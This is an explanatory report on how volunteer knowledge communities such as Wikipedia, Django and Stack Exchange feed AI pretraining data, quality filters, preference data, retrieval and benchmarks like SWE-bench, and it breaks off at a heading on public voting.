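# Volunteer knowledge communities as infrastructure for AI training and evaluation

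## What are volunteer knowledge communities, and why call them infrastructure?

A volunteer knowledge community is a group of mostly unpaid people who make and check a shared body of text, code, data or judgements under their own rules. Examples include Wikipedia's editors, the people who answer strangers' questions on sites such as Stack Overflow, and the programmers around many open-source projects, whose code anyone may read, copy and change. Most of this work serves purposes unrelated to artificial intelligence, but AI developers train models on it and build tests from it. They also ask members of the public to look for the models' faults.

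### One bug fix, from report to recall

Django is a free toolkit for building websites in the programming language Python. In *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, Robert Grosse reported a small flaw in how it checks usernames. Django compares each name with a pattern of permitted characters, but the symbol marking the end of the pattern also allowed a line break after the last character. Grosse suggested changing the symbols at both ends of the pattern, and Ryan Schave took on the fix. A commenter then pointed out that the tests did not cover a line break at the start of a name. The old opening symbol already rejected one, so the final version changed only the closing symbol.

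The fix reached Django as a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code. A maintainer, someone who decides what enters the project and keeps it working, accepts or rejects it. An accepted pull request contains a description of the fault, a correction that people agreed on and, often, tests that show whether the correction works. *SWE-bench* (2023) turned such pull requests into a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models. It started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept accepted ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. A model is given the issue and the old code, and must write a fix that passes tests it can't see. Grosse's username bug became one of the tasks.

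OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned three other models over 15 turns, varying the wording, to find out whether they had memorized the answers. Given only the identification number of the username task, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the gist of the bug report and the exact correction, with the file name and line numbers. The correction was the version that came out of review, which changed the ending and left the opening alone. Gemini also put that version in its account of the bug report, where Grosse had proposed a different one. GPT-5.2 similarly reproduced a fix for a wasted database query, a fault that Augustin had both reported and taken on in *ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None*.

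OpenAI concluded that the models had seen some of the tasks in training. It is harder to tell how the tasks got there, since Django's code and the benchmark built from it are both public. Training starts with pretraining, the largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous amount of it. In post-training, the developer then shapes the model's behavior with examples, people's preferences or tasks that a computer can check. Django's code most likely came in during pretraining, but that is a guess. The models recalled the tasks under persistent questioning, but when a chatbot helps someone write a new login page, nobody can normally see whose old fixes it learned from.

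### Peer production, and work done for other reasons

Economists were puzzled that strangers could produce good software without a boss or prices to guide them. The legal scholar Yochai Benkler offered the best-known explanation in *Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and The Nature of the Firm* (2002), calling the arrangement commons-based peer production. People choose their own tasks and pool the results. The theory is that they know better than any manager what they are good at and feel like doing. In *Peer Production and Cooperation*, Benkler later gave peer production three defining features: participants decide what needs doing and also do it, their motives are mixed and often have nothing to do with money, and authority over the work does not come from owning it.

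The owner of a website does not always control what its volunteers have written. The company Internet Brands owned the travel guide Wikitravel, but when the volunteer editors came to dislike its policies, they left, took the text with them under its Creative Commons license, and started Wikivoyage. Yelp's reviewers could not do that so easily, because the company keeps a proprietary claim over the database. Benkler calls Yelp's kind "firm-hosted" peer production. The term "volunteer knowledge community" covers both kinds, since AI developers draw on both. It is narrower than Benkler's term in that most of the contributors must be unpaid, which excludes a free-software project staffed mainly by company engineers, even if its code is open.

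Grosse's report was a by-product contribution, work done for another purpose that AI developers later put to use. Someone who compares two chatbot answers on a public website and votes for the better one makes a purpose-made contribution, volunteered knowingly for AI. So does an unpaid red-teamer, who deliberately tries to make a model fail or misbehave so that its developer can find and fix the fault. AI developers can ask for more votes, but they can't very well ask for more bug reports like Grosse's, because those depend on people having their own reasons to care about Django.

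Not all unpaid work is volunteering. For example, people used to have to type out blurry words for a system called reCAPTCHA to get into a website. The system's designers used the answers to help transcribe scans of old books, but people typed them to get access to the website.

All of this falls under the broader idea of data labor. In *A roadmap toward empowering the labor force behind AI*, Li, Vincent and colleagues (2023) define it as "activities that produce digital records useful for capital generation", which includes both editing Wikipedia and clicking on a search result. They classify data labor using six questions: whether people know that someone is capturing their work, whether they know its end use, whether the work needs collaboration, whether the result is open to the public, how easily others could replace it, and whether it overlaps with how people earn a living. The end-use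 question separates by-product from purpose-made contributions, and the livelihood question separates volunteers from paid data workers.

Calling data labor does not by itself establish that anyone is owed payment for it. *Data Leverage* (2020) recounts the argument that data is labor, not the "exhaust" of using technology, and therefore deserves some kind of payment. But an editor who publishes under a license that allows commercial reuse has done real work and has also agreed to let companies profit from it, whether or not the editor had AI training in mind.

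### Who counts as a volunteer

Here, a volunteer is anyone who is not paid for the contribution in question, whatever their job. This clearly excludes paid data workers, who label images or rate a model's answers for a wage or a fee per task, and whose disputes are labour disputes. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025), for instance, came out of a seven-month project in which members of a workers' union charted the companies in the trade from their own knowledge and experience.

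People in between, such as a maintainer who lives off support contracts, are harder to classify. Benkler noted in 2002 that some programmers contribute in the hope of getting consulting or service work, but argued that this hope rarely determines which project they choose or what they do there. The definition applies to each contribution separately, so a maintainer does paid work when a client pays for a particular repair, and volunteers when reading a stranger's patch on a Sunday evening. If the maintainer has a broader contract to "keep the project healthy", that evening's work is partly paid.

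An engineer who contributes during working hours is not a volunteer for those hours, even though the project may still be peer production in Benkler's sense. In mid-2025, the Django Software Foundation offered a contractor $82.26 an hour for duties that included sorting incoming reports and reviewing and merging pull requests (*DSF calls for applicants for a Django Fellow*). The Fellow program began in 2014, before Grosse's report, so some of the checking in the username story may have been paid work. The public ticket doesn't record who was paid, which is a problem for any count of "volunteer" contributions to open-source software.

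Prizes and bounties pay for results. Someone who writes exam questions for AI models in the hope of a prize makes a purpose-made contribution, but the definition oddly counts only the losers as volunteers, though they may have worked just as hard as the winners. Benkler treats prize systems as a separate model for roughly this reason, since the organizer gets work from many people and pays few of them. It seems best to call these people prize entrants and say how many won money. Bounty hunters, who report security flaws for a reward, are likewise paid when a report proves valid, but the people who have to read the reports may well be volunteers. That reading became unbearable at the software project curl, and *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) cites the project for ending its bounty program in January 2026.

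### What the word "infrastructure" claims

In everyday use, "infrastructure" means something that many other activities depend on and hardly anyone thinks about until it fails. Schave's username fix fits that definition fairly well. Users of the benchmark had little reason to think about it until scores were no longer very informative and OpenAI reviewed the original fixes to find out why.

The legal scholar Brett Frischmann (2005) defined infrastructure in a stricter, economic sense. A resource qualifies if people can use it without using it up, if demand for it comes mainly from productive activity that requires it as an input, and if it feeds into a wide range of goods and services. A road qualifies because most of its value comes from the commerce, work and visits it makes possible rather than from the pleasure of driving.

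Wikipedia's text and Django's code easily meet the first condition. The range of uses is wide too: *The Realienation of the Commons* (McDowell and Vetter, 2024) lists search engines, voice assistants and chatbots among the commercial products that reuse material from Wikipedia and its sister projects. The condition about demand is harder to meet. Many people read an encyclopedia because they want to know something, which is consumption rather than production. A more serious problem is that Frischmann's condition refers to activity that *requires* the resource, and AI developers may use volunteers' work without requiring it. They might pay for a substitute or have a model write one. Calling this work "infrastructure" therefore implies that developers depend on it, which needs separate evidence.

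### Copying is free, checking is not

Text and code are nonrival, meaning one person can use them without leaving less for others. Gemini's recall of the username fix left Django's code fully available to everyone else. Benkler concluded in 2002 that, for information in general, getting people to produce it is a problem but sharing it out afterwards is not. On his account, free riders do no harm as long as they don't get in the way of contributors.

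In the same article, Benkler argued that a peer production project is limited by whether the work divides into independent pieces, how small the pieces are, and how much effort it takes to check and combine them, not by its total size. If a project can't easily defend itself against incompetent or malicious contributions, it will fail at the checking and combining stage, or someone will have to take it over and run it like a firm.

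The time people spend checking contributions is a different kind of good, because an hour a volunteer spends on one pull request can't be spent on another. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (2026) defines reviewer capacity as the time and expertise available to assess contributions, and treats it as a finite shared resource. Suppose a project has *H* hours a week for review, each submission takes *r* hours, and a share *p* of submissions is worth accepting. If reviewers can't tell good from bad at a glance, the project gains *pH/r* good contributions a week. With ten hours, half an hour per submission and one good submission in four, the project gains five good contributions. If poor submissions increase until only one in twenty is good, the same ten hours yield one.

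That formula leaves out the time it takes to write a submission, which used to protect reviewers by limiting how many plausible patches they received. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* argues that AI tools weaken this restraint while maintainers' time and energy remain limited. "AI slop" means low-value AI-generated material that people submit with little checking. It doesn't include accurate work done with AI's help, which may even save reviewers time. The shortage of maintainers' time predates AI. *You can contribute if you* (2026) describes a persistent tension in open-source software between the growth of a community and the capacity of its maintainers.

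Review capacity behaves somewhat like a road, which Frischmann would call a partially nonrival good. One more car delays nobody on an empty road, but past a certain point each extra car slows all the others. The remedies are to add capacity, as paying a Django Fellow does for code review, or to limit traffic. Review capacity may not recover overnight as a congested road does, because a maintainer who has had enough may not come back.

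Even pure copying may do harm indirectly if it changes how people feel about contributing. Benkler mentions volunteer moderators at the internet company AOL who may have left when they realized their work raised the company's value. But he also gives a large counterexample, free software, where some contributors made billions and others kept working for nothing. McDowell and Vetter cite interviews in which some contributors to Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database, disliked the idea of volunteering for the profit of large businesses, though contributors in general knew little about who used their data. It is unclear from this evidence how common that dislike is or whether it makes anyone stop contributing.

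There are therefore three claims to distinguish. The first is that AI developers *use* volunteers' work. The username fix shows this in one case, and training records, datasets and benchmarks can show it more widely. The second is that developers *need* the work, meaning that models or tests would be noticeably worse without it and no affordable substitute exists. A model's ability to recite a bug fix is not evidence of this. The third is that the work is *running out*. Copying doesn't deplete text, so this must mean that volunteers are contributing less or no longer have the time to check what others send them.

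## How does volunteers' work get into an AI model?

The username fix from Django probably reached Google's and OpenAI's models as ordinary training text, which is one of several routes. Developers also use volunteers' votes and citations to judge pages that other people wrote, and they can turn votes into examples of better and worse answers. Some volunteers write text or record speech specifically for use in AI. A chatbot can also read a volunteer-written page while answering a question, even if it wasn't trained on that page.

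### Text and code for pretraining

*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes the copying in unusual detail. To test whether a good language model could be trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text, the researchers collected eight terabytes of it from 30 sources. These included Wikipedia and seven sister projects, one of which was Wikivoyage, the travel guide that volunteers took away from Internet Brands. For these projects, the researchers downloaded the official database files of March 2025, which also contained the talk pages where editors argue about changes, and kept the latest version of each page. They converted the wiki markup to plain text, removed non-English, very short and near-duplicate documents, and masked personal details such as email addresses. This reduced about 64 million documents to 16 million.

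They took Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow, from copies on the Internet Archive. They took discussions of issues and pull requests from GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code. The code itself came from the Stack v2, a large public collection. They limited it to 15 programming languages and used classifiers to keep educational, well-documented files, which helped shrink it from 4.8 terabytes to 260 gigabytes. Stack Exchange lost only about 7% of its documents, though its filters were also milder.

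The developer then decides how often to train the model on each source. The data mix is each source's share of the training tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For the Comma model, Kandpal and colleagues gave Stack Exchange 13.5% of the mix, code 13.0%, the Wikimedia projects 8.6%, and GitHub issues and pull requests 6.1%. With smaller wikis and the chat logs of the Ubuntu software community, these sources make up about 43% of the mix. Volunteers didn't produce all of that, since company engineers write a lot of open-source code.

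Olmo 3, a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI released with their training data, has a very different mix of sources. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies 76.1% of the pretraining tokens. GitHub code supplies 6.9%, and arXiv, where scientists post papers, supplies 0.86%. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together supply 0.04%.

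The difference comes mainly from what else each developer was willing to use. Most web pages have no open license, so Kandpal and colleagues had to leave them out, and work from communities that license it openly made up much of what remained. The 0.04% is a minimum, because Olmo 3's Common Crawl portion may include pages from Stack Exchange and Reddit, which have no entries of their own in its list, and other sites' copies of Wikipedia articles.

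*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) lists Reddit as its own entry in its data mix, but that research project used small models and a mix of only 60 billion tokens, compared with 5.9 trillion in Olmo 3's.

| Source | Comma, from Kandpal and colleagues | Olmo 3 pretraining, from Ettinger and colleagues | Small research mix, from *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* |
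|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia (with sister projects in the first two columns) | 8.6% | 0.04% | 6.0% |
| Stack Exchange | 13.5% | no separate entry | no separate entry |
| Open-source code | 13.0% | 6.9% | no separate entry |
| GitHub issues and pull requests | 6.1% | no separate entry | no separate entry |
| Reddit | no separate entry | no separate entry | 11.9% |
| arXiv | 3.3% | 0.86% | no separate entry |

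Volunteers' text is harder to find in several training mixes from 2026. *OPEN-1B* (2026) documents a training run that outsiders can audit, but its mix of about 450 billion tokens has no separate Wikipedia source. The mix combines two filtered web collections, open-source code, and mathematical and scientific texts that include arXiv papers. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) puts encyclopedia text in a row labeled "Etc.", with news and articles. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) divides the 23.8 trillion training tokens of the company Reflection's model Beam into five categories. Code makes up 35.5% and science and engineering 23.9%, but a Wikipedia article could be in any of several categories.

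Better documentation is possible at this scale. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes Soofi S, which trained on about 27 trillion tokens. Its developers name every dataset they used, state how many times they repeated each one, and list the datasets they considered but rejected. Academic and wiki text together make up about 6.4% of the second training phase.

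Volunteers' text can also return after pretraining as questions written by other models, a form that is easy to miss. Ettinger and colleagues followed Olmo 3's pretraining with a shorter stage, which they call midtraining, on 100 billion tokens of selected material. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini rewrite posts and comments from academically relevant Reddit forums as multiple-choice questions, which supplied 5.9% of the stage's tokens. Another model wrote reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia passages. This material supplied 3.0%, or 3 billion tokens, more than the 2.5 billion tokens of Wikipedia and Wikibooks text in pretraining.

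Both sets are synthetic data, meaning training data written by a model, but the model worked from volunteers' material. They also seem to have been useful. In small trials, compared with web text alone, the Reddit questions raised scores on non-science multiple-choice tests by more than two points, and the Wikipedia questions raised question-answering scores by nearly two. These trials don't show whether textbooks would have done just as well. Experiments that remove a source from training, covered later in this report, are better evidence that the source is needed.

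Olmo 3 came out in late 2025, but its copy of Wikipedia dates from March 2023 and its arXiv papers from April 2023 or earlier. Newer copies of Wikipedia are free to download, so the developer presumably had no pressing need for fresh encyclopedia text for pretraining.

### How a small source gets a larger share

Developers often show a model valued sources more frequently than the size of those sources alone would suggest. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, gives an example. OpenAI had collected 499 billion tokens, including 3 billion from Wikipedia, and trained the model on 300 billion.

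Suppose a developer collects *N* tokens, *n* of them from one source, and that source makes up a share *w* of the *T* tokens used in training. The source is then upweighted by a factor of *w* / (*n*/*N*), and the model makes *wT*/*n* passes over it. Wikipedia was 0.6% of the tokens OpenAI collected and 3% of those used in training, so it was upweighted by a factor of about five. The model made 0.03 × 300 billion / 3 billion, or three, passes over it. OpenAI's table gives 3.4, and rounding in the published figures can account for the difference.

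Common Crawl's share, by contrast, fell from 82% of the collection to 60% of training, with less than half a pass through the data. The share of WebText2, a set of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, rose the most, from 3.8% of the collection to 22% of training. The table gives 2.9 passes for WebText2, but the formula gives about 3.5, and rounding can't explain a gap that large.

OpenAI sampled these sources more often because it considered them better, and accepted a little overfitting, in which a model memorizes particular texts instead of learning general patterns. DeepMind made similar choices for its model Gopher, described in *Scaling Language Models* (2021). It set Wikipedia's share at 2% so that the model would train on all of it once, and GitHub's at 3% so that the model would train mainly on ordinary text but also on some code.

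Wikipedia and Wikibooks made up 0.04% of both the 9.3 trillion tokens available for Olmo 3 and its training mix, so they got no upweighting. By the same arithmetic, training made about two-thirds of a pass over them on average, and about three passes over GitHub code, which rose from 1.5% of the available text to 6.9% of the mix. Olmo 3's mix gave extra weight to code and mathematics, as GPT-3's did to Wikipedia.

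Ettinger and colleagues trained many tiny models on different mixes of sources, measured how well each did on a set of tests, and used the results to predict the best mix. The method produced different mixes when they switched to tests that emphasized question answering, mathematics or code.

Some developers still upweight volunteers' text. When Kandpal and colleagues trained Comma on a trillion tokens, they repeated the Wikimedia projects and Stack Exchange six times each. Patents made up 36% of their filtered text but only 4% of the training mix. The researchers based the weights partly on trial models, each trained on a single large source, and assumed that the small sources were good.

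### What closed developers disclose

OpenAI's table of GPT-3's training data is six years old, and the developers of the leading closed models now publish no equivalent. Public documents therefore don't show what share of these models' training data comes from Wikipedia or Stack Exchange, or how many times that material is repeated in training. Vetter, Jiang and McDowell interviewed experts about Wikipedia's relationship with language models, and one of their main findings was that its role in training is unclear.

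Even developers who give their models away have become vaguer about training data. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 models, none of them closed, against 24 requirements for disclosure about pretraining. Of these, 27 were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the finished model but the developer shares little of what went into it. None of the 27 met the requirement to describe which domains the data came from. Only three of the other 14 did, although the developers of those 14 release much more about their training data.

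Later models often came with less information than earlier ones. Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of consecutive releases and found that the disclosure score fell in 11 and rose in six. Meta's report on the first Llama named its training data sources and their shares, while its later reports gave only general descriptions or broad categories. Scores for the Chinese developer DeepSeek fell from six to three out of a possible 24. Partial information earned no credit, so a developer could fail a requirement and still have disclosed something.

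Outsiders can sometimes infer what kinds of text were used to build a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. A common way to build one is to start with very small units and repeatedly merge the pair that occurs most often in a sample of text. The order of the merges therefore reflects what was common in the sample. If pieces of computer code merge early, the sample probably contained a lot of code.

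*Data Mixture Inference* (2024) uses these clues to estimate what several companies' samples contained. It estimates that the sample for GPT-4o's tokenizer was 33% code and had no wiki text, while the sample for the Claude tokenizer was 58% code and 3.7% wiki text. A tokenizer's sample can differ a lot from the text that the model later trains on, so the estimate for GPT-4o doesn't show that the model never trained on Wikipedia.

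### Votes and citations as a quality filter

Reddit users helped to build GPT-3 by sharing and upvoting links, although they did not write most of the text it learned from. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) describes how OpenAI made WebText, the predecessor of WebText2, which was part of GPT-3's training data. OpenAI collected web pages that people had linked to on Reddit up to December 2017, keeping only those whose links had earned at least three "karma", a measure of other users' approval. It treated this threshold as a rough sign that people had found a link interesting or useful. WebText2 added links from the first ten months of 2018.

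Reddit's users judged that the linked page was worth reading, though a journalist or a company might have written it. In GPT-3, such judgements determined which pages supplied 22% of the training tokens. They are a by-product contribution even though they contain no prose, and a count of Reddit text in a data mix would miss them.

Votes only cover pages that someone has linked to, so developers train a classifier, a small program that sorts documents, to judge other pages. The classifier learns what distinguishes good pages from ordinary ones by studying examples of each. It then scores billions of other pages, and the developers keep those that score best. OpenAI filtered Common Crawl for GPT-3 in a similar way, selecting pages by their resemblance to collections it considered good. Filtering cut 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes.

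Developers can take the good examples from pages cited in Wikipedia's footnotes, on the theory that a page an editor chose to cite is probably better than a random one. They can also train on the cited pages directly. The data mix in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* includes a source named "Wikiref", which appears to consist of such pages and supplies 7.4% of the tokens, more than Wikipedia itself.

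On the Reddit forum r/ExplainLikeImFive, people ask questions and others try to answer them in simple language. DataComp-LM, a project for comparing ways of selecting training data, used text from the forum as good examples for a classifier, along with OpenHermes-2.5, a collection of mostly model-written instructions and answers. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes the resulting web collection as the top 10% of an already filtered and deduplicated set of pages. The forum's volunteers thus helped determine which of those pages went into the training data.

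Ettinger and colleagues used the same two sources of good examples for Olmo 3 and added two collections of chatbot conversations. For ordinary examples, they took 30 gigabytes of general web text. They sorted pages into 24 topics and divided each topic into 20 quality levels, so that better pages could appear more often in training. In one of their examples, they drop the worst 40% of pages and use the best 5% seven times. A page that resembles a good Reddit explanation can therefore have many times the influence of a page that doesn't, though the resemblance doesn't guarantee that its explanation is right.

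This filter is still in use. *OPEN-1B*, from September 2026, relies on DataComp-LM's web collection and did not filter it again for quality. The filter doesn't need new volunteer work, because its classifier has already learned from the forum dataset, which researchers published in 2019. Developers could keep running the classifier indefinitely even if everyone stopped answering questions on r/ExplainLikeImFive.

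Developers are also replacing volunteers' judgements with those of language models. For Beam, Reflection wrote instructions telling a language model how to recognize a good web page, had it label several hundred thousand pages, and trained a small classifier on the labels. *Beam Model Technical Report* compares this classifier with DataComp-LM's on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a sample of ordinary web pages, Reflection's scored 0.95 and DataComp-LM's 0.60.

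That test almost inevitably favors Reflection, because the "correct" answers came from the same sort of model-written labels that its classifier had learned from. A second test used pages that Reflection had picked by hand, and the scores were 0.91 and 0.65. The best evidence comes from training runs. With DataComp-LM's classifier, models would have needed about 1.35 times as much computing as with Reflection's to predict general web text equally well. Reflection chose the text for that test too, but the result doesn't depend on agreement with a model's labels. It suggests that developers no longer need Reddit to filter web pages, at least if they have a strong language model.

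Volunteers' judgement still plays a role in selecting Beam's code, though a smaller one. The same file often appears in several GitHub projects. Reflection needed only one copy and preferred the one from the project with more stars and forks. A star is roughly a bookmark or a sign of approval, and a fork is someone's own copy of a project, often made to change it. Because the copies of the file are identical, the choice makes little difference to the code the model is trained on.

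### Votes and reverts as preference data

The same votes can help train a model's behavior after pretraining. In post-training, developers often use preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same question, labeled to show which is better. A Stack Exchange question with two answers and a vote count for each already has nearly the same form.

Developers usually train a scoring model on the pairs. If it gives answer A a score of *a* and answer B a score of *b*, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded preferences as well as possible. Developers can then use the model to reward a chatbot for answers like the ones people preferred.

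Votes are a messy measure of preference, because an earlier answer has more time to collect them. Suppose an answer posted at nine in the morning gets 60 votes and one posted at noon gets 40. The first may be better, or more people may have seen it. If the counts are reversed, the noon answer got more votes despite having less time. A developer can keep only pairs in which the later answer has more votes. This doesn't help with jokes, which on many forums can get more votes than accurate answers regardless of when they are posted.

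Wikipedia editors constantly undo, or revert, one another's changes. Each revert pairs the version an editor rejected with the one they restored. Many reverts remove vandalism, so the better version is obvious. Others enforce a rule about sources or are part of an argument that continues on the talk page, and a model trained on only the two versions may learn the wrong reason for the revert.

AI researchers built preference data from community votes and edits before chatbots were widely used, when they had few other large collections of human comparisons. Recent open training recipes rely much more on models. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used Delta Learning, which pairs an answer from a stronger model with one from a weaker model and treats the stronger model's answer as better, so no person has to vote.

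Developers also train models on tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers. Bug fixes suit this method well. An accepted pull request with tests can become a training exercise, just as such pull requests became benchmark tasks in SWE-bench.

A related kind of by-product data helps train models to follow instructions. When programmers change a project's code, they attach a short message that describes the change. They write these messages for their colleagues, and probably few expected them to be used to train a model. In a dataset called CommitPackFT, the message serves as the instruction and the change as the correct response. Kandpal and colleagues included many parts of this dataset in the Common Pile, each covering a different programming language or file format.

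This route is easy to document when the developer publishes the dataset, since anyone can compare it with the original posts. Outsiders can't tell whether votes were used to train a closed model. Votes that people knowingly cast on chatbots' answers are a separate matter, better discussed with the leaderboards that use them.

### Answers and recordings made for AI

Some volunteers create data specifically for AI. OpenAssistant asked the public to write both sides of conversations between a person and a helpful chatbot, and to rate what others had written. Aya recruited speakers of many languages to write instructions and answers, because most such data was in English. Common Voice, a Mozilla Foundation project, collects recordings of people reading sentences aloud for use in speech recognition. Its volunteers also check one another's recordings.

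Data made for one model can stay in use longer than the model itself. In 2025, Kandpal and colleagues reused OpenAssistant and Aya in the Common Pile, as part of a collection of ready-made instructions, questions and answers. They took only the English portions because their dataset focused on English. That was reasonable, but it left out the non-English contributions that made Aya unusual.

The whole collection, which also contains many datasets with no connection to volunteers, made up 0.5% of Comma's main training mix. Its share rose to about 4.6% in a short final training stage that used the best material. In a small trial, leaving the collection out made little difference to most scores. These results are weak evidence of how much OpenAssistant and Aya helped chatbots, because data of this kind normally has its main effect in post-training, where developers use far less text.

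The obvious alternative to using volunteers' work is to pay people for data. Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) argue in *Economics of Sourcing Human Data* that paid platforms struggle to collect data that is both plentiful and good. Cheap, quick tasks produce large amounts of careless work, while longer freelance jobs produce better work more slowly. They argue that Wikipedia and Reddit avoid this problem because people contribute for their own reasons. They also note that some paid workers now have chatbots do their tasks, which defeats the purpose of asking a person.

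Part of their case rests on a well-known psychology experiment with preschool children who already liked drawing. Children who had been promised a reward for drawing later chose to draw less than the others, and their pictures were slightly worse. For AI, this would suggest that payment can spoil a task people might have enjoyed. But drawing is more fun than rating dozens of chatbot answers about tax forms, and it isn't clear that many people would rate answers for the enjoyment of it, so the experiment fits Wikipedia better than it fits annotation produced specifically for AI.

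Volunteers face stronger competition from language models than from paid workers. Model-written examples are cheap, and a developer can specify exactly the kind it wants. In Olmo 3's midtraining mix, about 58% of the tokens come from sources that Ettinger and colleagues label synthetic, including mathematics problems, code, step-by-step reasoning and instructions. Some of these, such as the Reddit and Wikipedia questions, began as human work that a model rewrote, so people contributed more to them than the label suggests.

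Data that volunteers make specifically for AI is usually the best documented, because an open project has to explain its task to the volunteers and normally publishes the result for others to use. But a company can then download the data and add it to a closed model without telling anyone.

### Reading a page while answering

A chatbot with web access doesn't have to rely on what it learned in training. It can use retrieval, which means it writes a search query, chooses from the results, and loads the text of one or more pages alongside the user's question. It then writes an answer from that text and, in many products, adds links. Retrieval doesn't change the model, so the chatbot has to fetch the page again the next time someone asks.

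Retrieval is still in use. *Beam Model Technical Report* lists web search, along with programming and mathematics, among the skills that Reflection trained in its 2026 model. Retrieval also gives a model access to information newer than its training text. A model trained on Olmo 3's copy of Wikipedia could not learn from that copy who won an election in 2024, but it could look up the article.

Retrieval depends on volunteers continuing to review articles, while pretraining depends mostly on text that already exists. One copy of an encyclopedia is enough for training, and a copy from 2023 will evidently do. But a chatbot that looks up today's officeholder relies on someone having updated the article since the previous one resigned. If a vandal changes the name and the chatbot fetches the page before an editor notices, the mistake can end up in its answer.

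A chatbot looking up an officeholder's name doesn't necessarily need Wikipedia, since the government's own website or a newspaper may also have it. Chatbots probably depend most on volunteers where they maintain the only good page on a subject, such as an obscure software error or a minor river. A company can also store its own copy of Wikipedia and refresh it regularly, in which case its chatbot relies on the editors' work without visiting their site.

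Retrieval is easier to observe than pretraining in one respect, because the links in an answer show some of the pages the chatbot used. Outsiders can ask a chatbot many questions and count how often it links to each site. Their counts will be incomplete, since a chatbot may read pages it doesn't link to, and the results can change whenever the company adjusts its search system. A site's operator may see the chatbot's request in its server logs, but not the user's question or whether the answer used any of the page.

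## Who builds and repairs the tests that AI models are scored on?

Developers also rely on volunteers for the tests they run on trained models. Some benchmarks reuse work people did for other purposes, such as encyclopedia articles and bug fixes. Others come from open calls, where anyone can send in a question, or from websites where the public votes on chatbots' answers. Someone then has to find and fix the wrong answers and broken tasks. For the two benchmarks with the best records, most of this work seems to be paid.

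### Tests made from existing work

SQuAD, a reading test with more than 100,000 questions, was a standard benchmark before chatbots. Paid crowdworkers wrote its questions about passages from Wikipedia, which volunteers had written. MATH, from 2021, consists of problems from American school competitions with worked solutions. Many came through Art of Problem Solving, a discussion website where hobbyists had collected the problems, typed them up and explained how to solve them.

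SWE-bench reused more of the projects' finished work, including their tests. After choosing suitable pull requests, *SWE-bench* ran each project's tests on the code before and after the fix. It kept only tasks with at least one "fail-to-pass" test, meaning one that failed before the fix and passed after it. For Django's username bug, that would be a test that tries a name ending in a line break. The old code accepts the name, so the test fails, and the corrected code rejects it, so the test passes. *SWE-bench* also dropped pull requests whose code would not install or run. *SWT-Bench* (2024), a related benchmark built from the same data, reports a final count of 2,294 tasks, about one in 40 of the original pull requests.

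A model's fix must also pass regression tests, which passed before the change and should still pass after it. Programmers wrote most of these long before the fix, to stop their colleagues from breaking the code. According to *SWT-Bench*, the average pull request in the set adds about three new test cases, while many of the projects already had hundreds or thousands. These existing tests covered about 70% of the lines that needed changing.

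Before the researchers started, other people had made nearly all the judgements about each task. A user had noticed a fault and described it, someone had written a correction with tests, and a maintainer had read both and decided they were good enough. The researchers chose the projects, wrote the software that filtered the pull requests, and got old versions of the code running again. This took a lot of engineering, but they didn't have to work out whether any particular fix was right. People did some of the earlier work on company time or, like Django's Fellows, under contract, but there is no count of how much.

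### Tests written by open call

Researchers at Google organized BIG-bench using the methods of open-source software. Anyone could propose a task by sending a pull request, which other contributors reviewed. Hundreds of researchers took part, and people whose tasks were accepted became co-authors on the paper.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI offered experts money for questions that the best models couldn't answer. Phan, Gatti and colleagues introduced the resulting benchmark on the two organizations' behalf in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). Nearly 1,000 people contributed, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees. The journal version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), names the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the "HLE Contributors Consortium" as authors.

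Contributors submitted each question with its answer and an explanation, and the organizers' system tested it on several models. A question with an exact answer advanced only if every model got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question could advance if one model got it right, since a model can guess. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions reached reviewers with graduate degrees, who suggested improvements. About 6,000 of these became candidates. The organizers and expert reviewers then chose 2,500 for the public exam and others for a private set, which can show whether a model does suspiciously well on the questions that anyone can download.

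The $500,000 prize pool paid $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, so at least 1,950 of the 2,500 public questions (78%) won no money. The people who wrote them could still become co-authors of a paper that was later published in *Nature*, which many academics would value more than $500. Roughly 7,000 questions that the models couldn't answer didn't become candidates, and brought their writers neither money nor co-authorship. The number of people who won money is less clear, because one person could win several prizes.

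Open calls also help with languages that a developer's staff don't speak. For INCLUDE, contributors around the world collected questions from local school, university and professional exams in dozens of languages. Exam boards had written the questions, and the contributors mostly found, copied and checked them. Some contributors came from the community behind Aya, the multilingual training dataset.

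Global MMLU took the cheaper approach of translating an existing English-language exam, and both paid and volunteer speakers checked the translations. The testing company Artificial Analysis uses a short version with about 400 questions in each of 16 languages, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The weakness of translation is that the questions keep their original subject matter, such as American law, even in a language like Yoruba.

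### Letting the public vote

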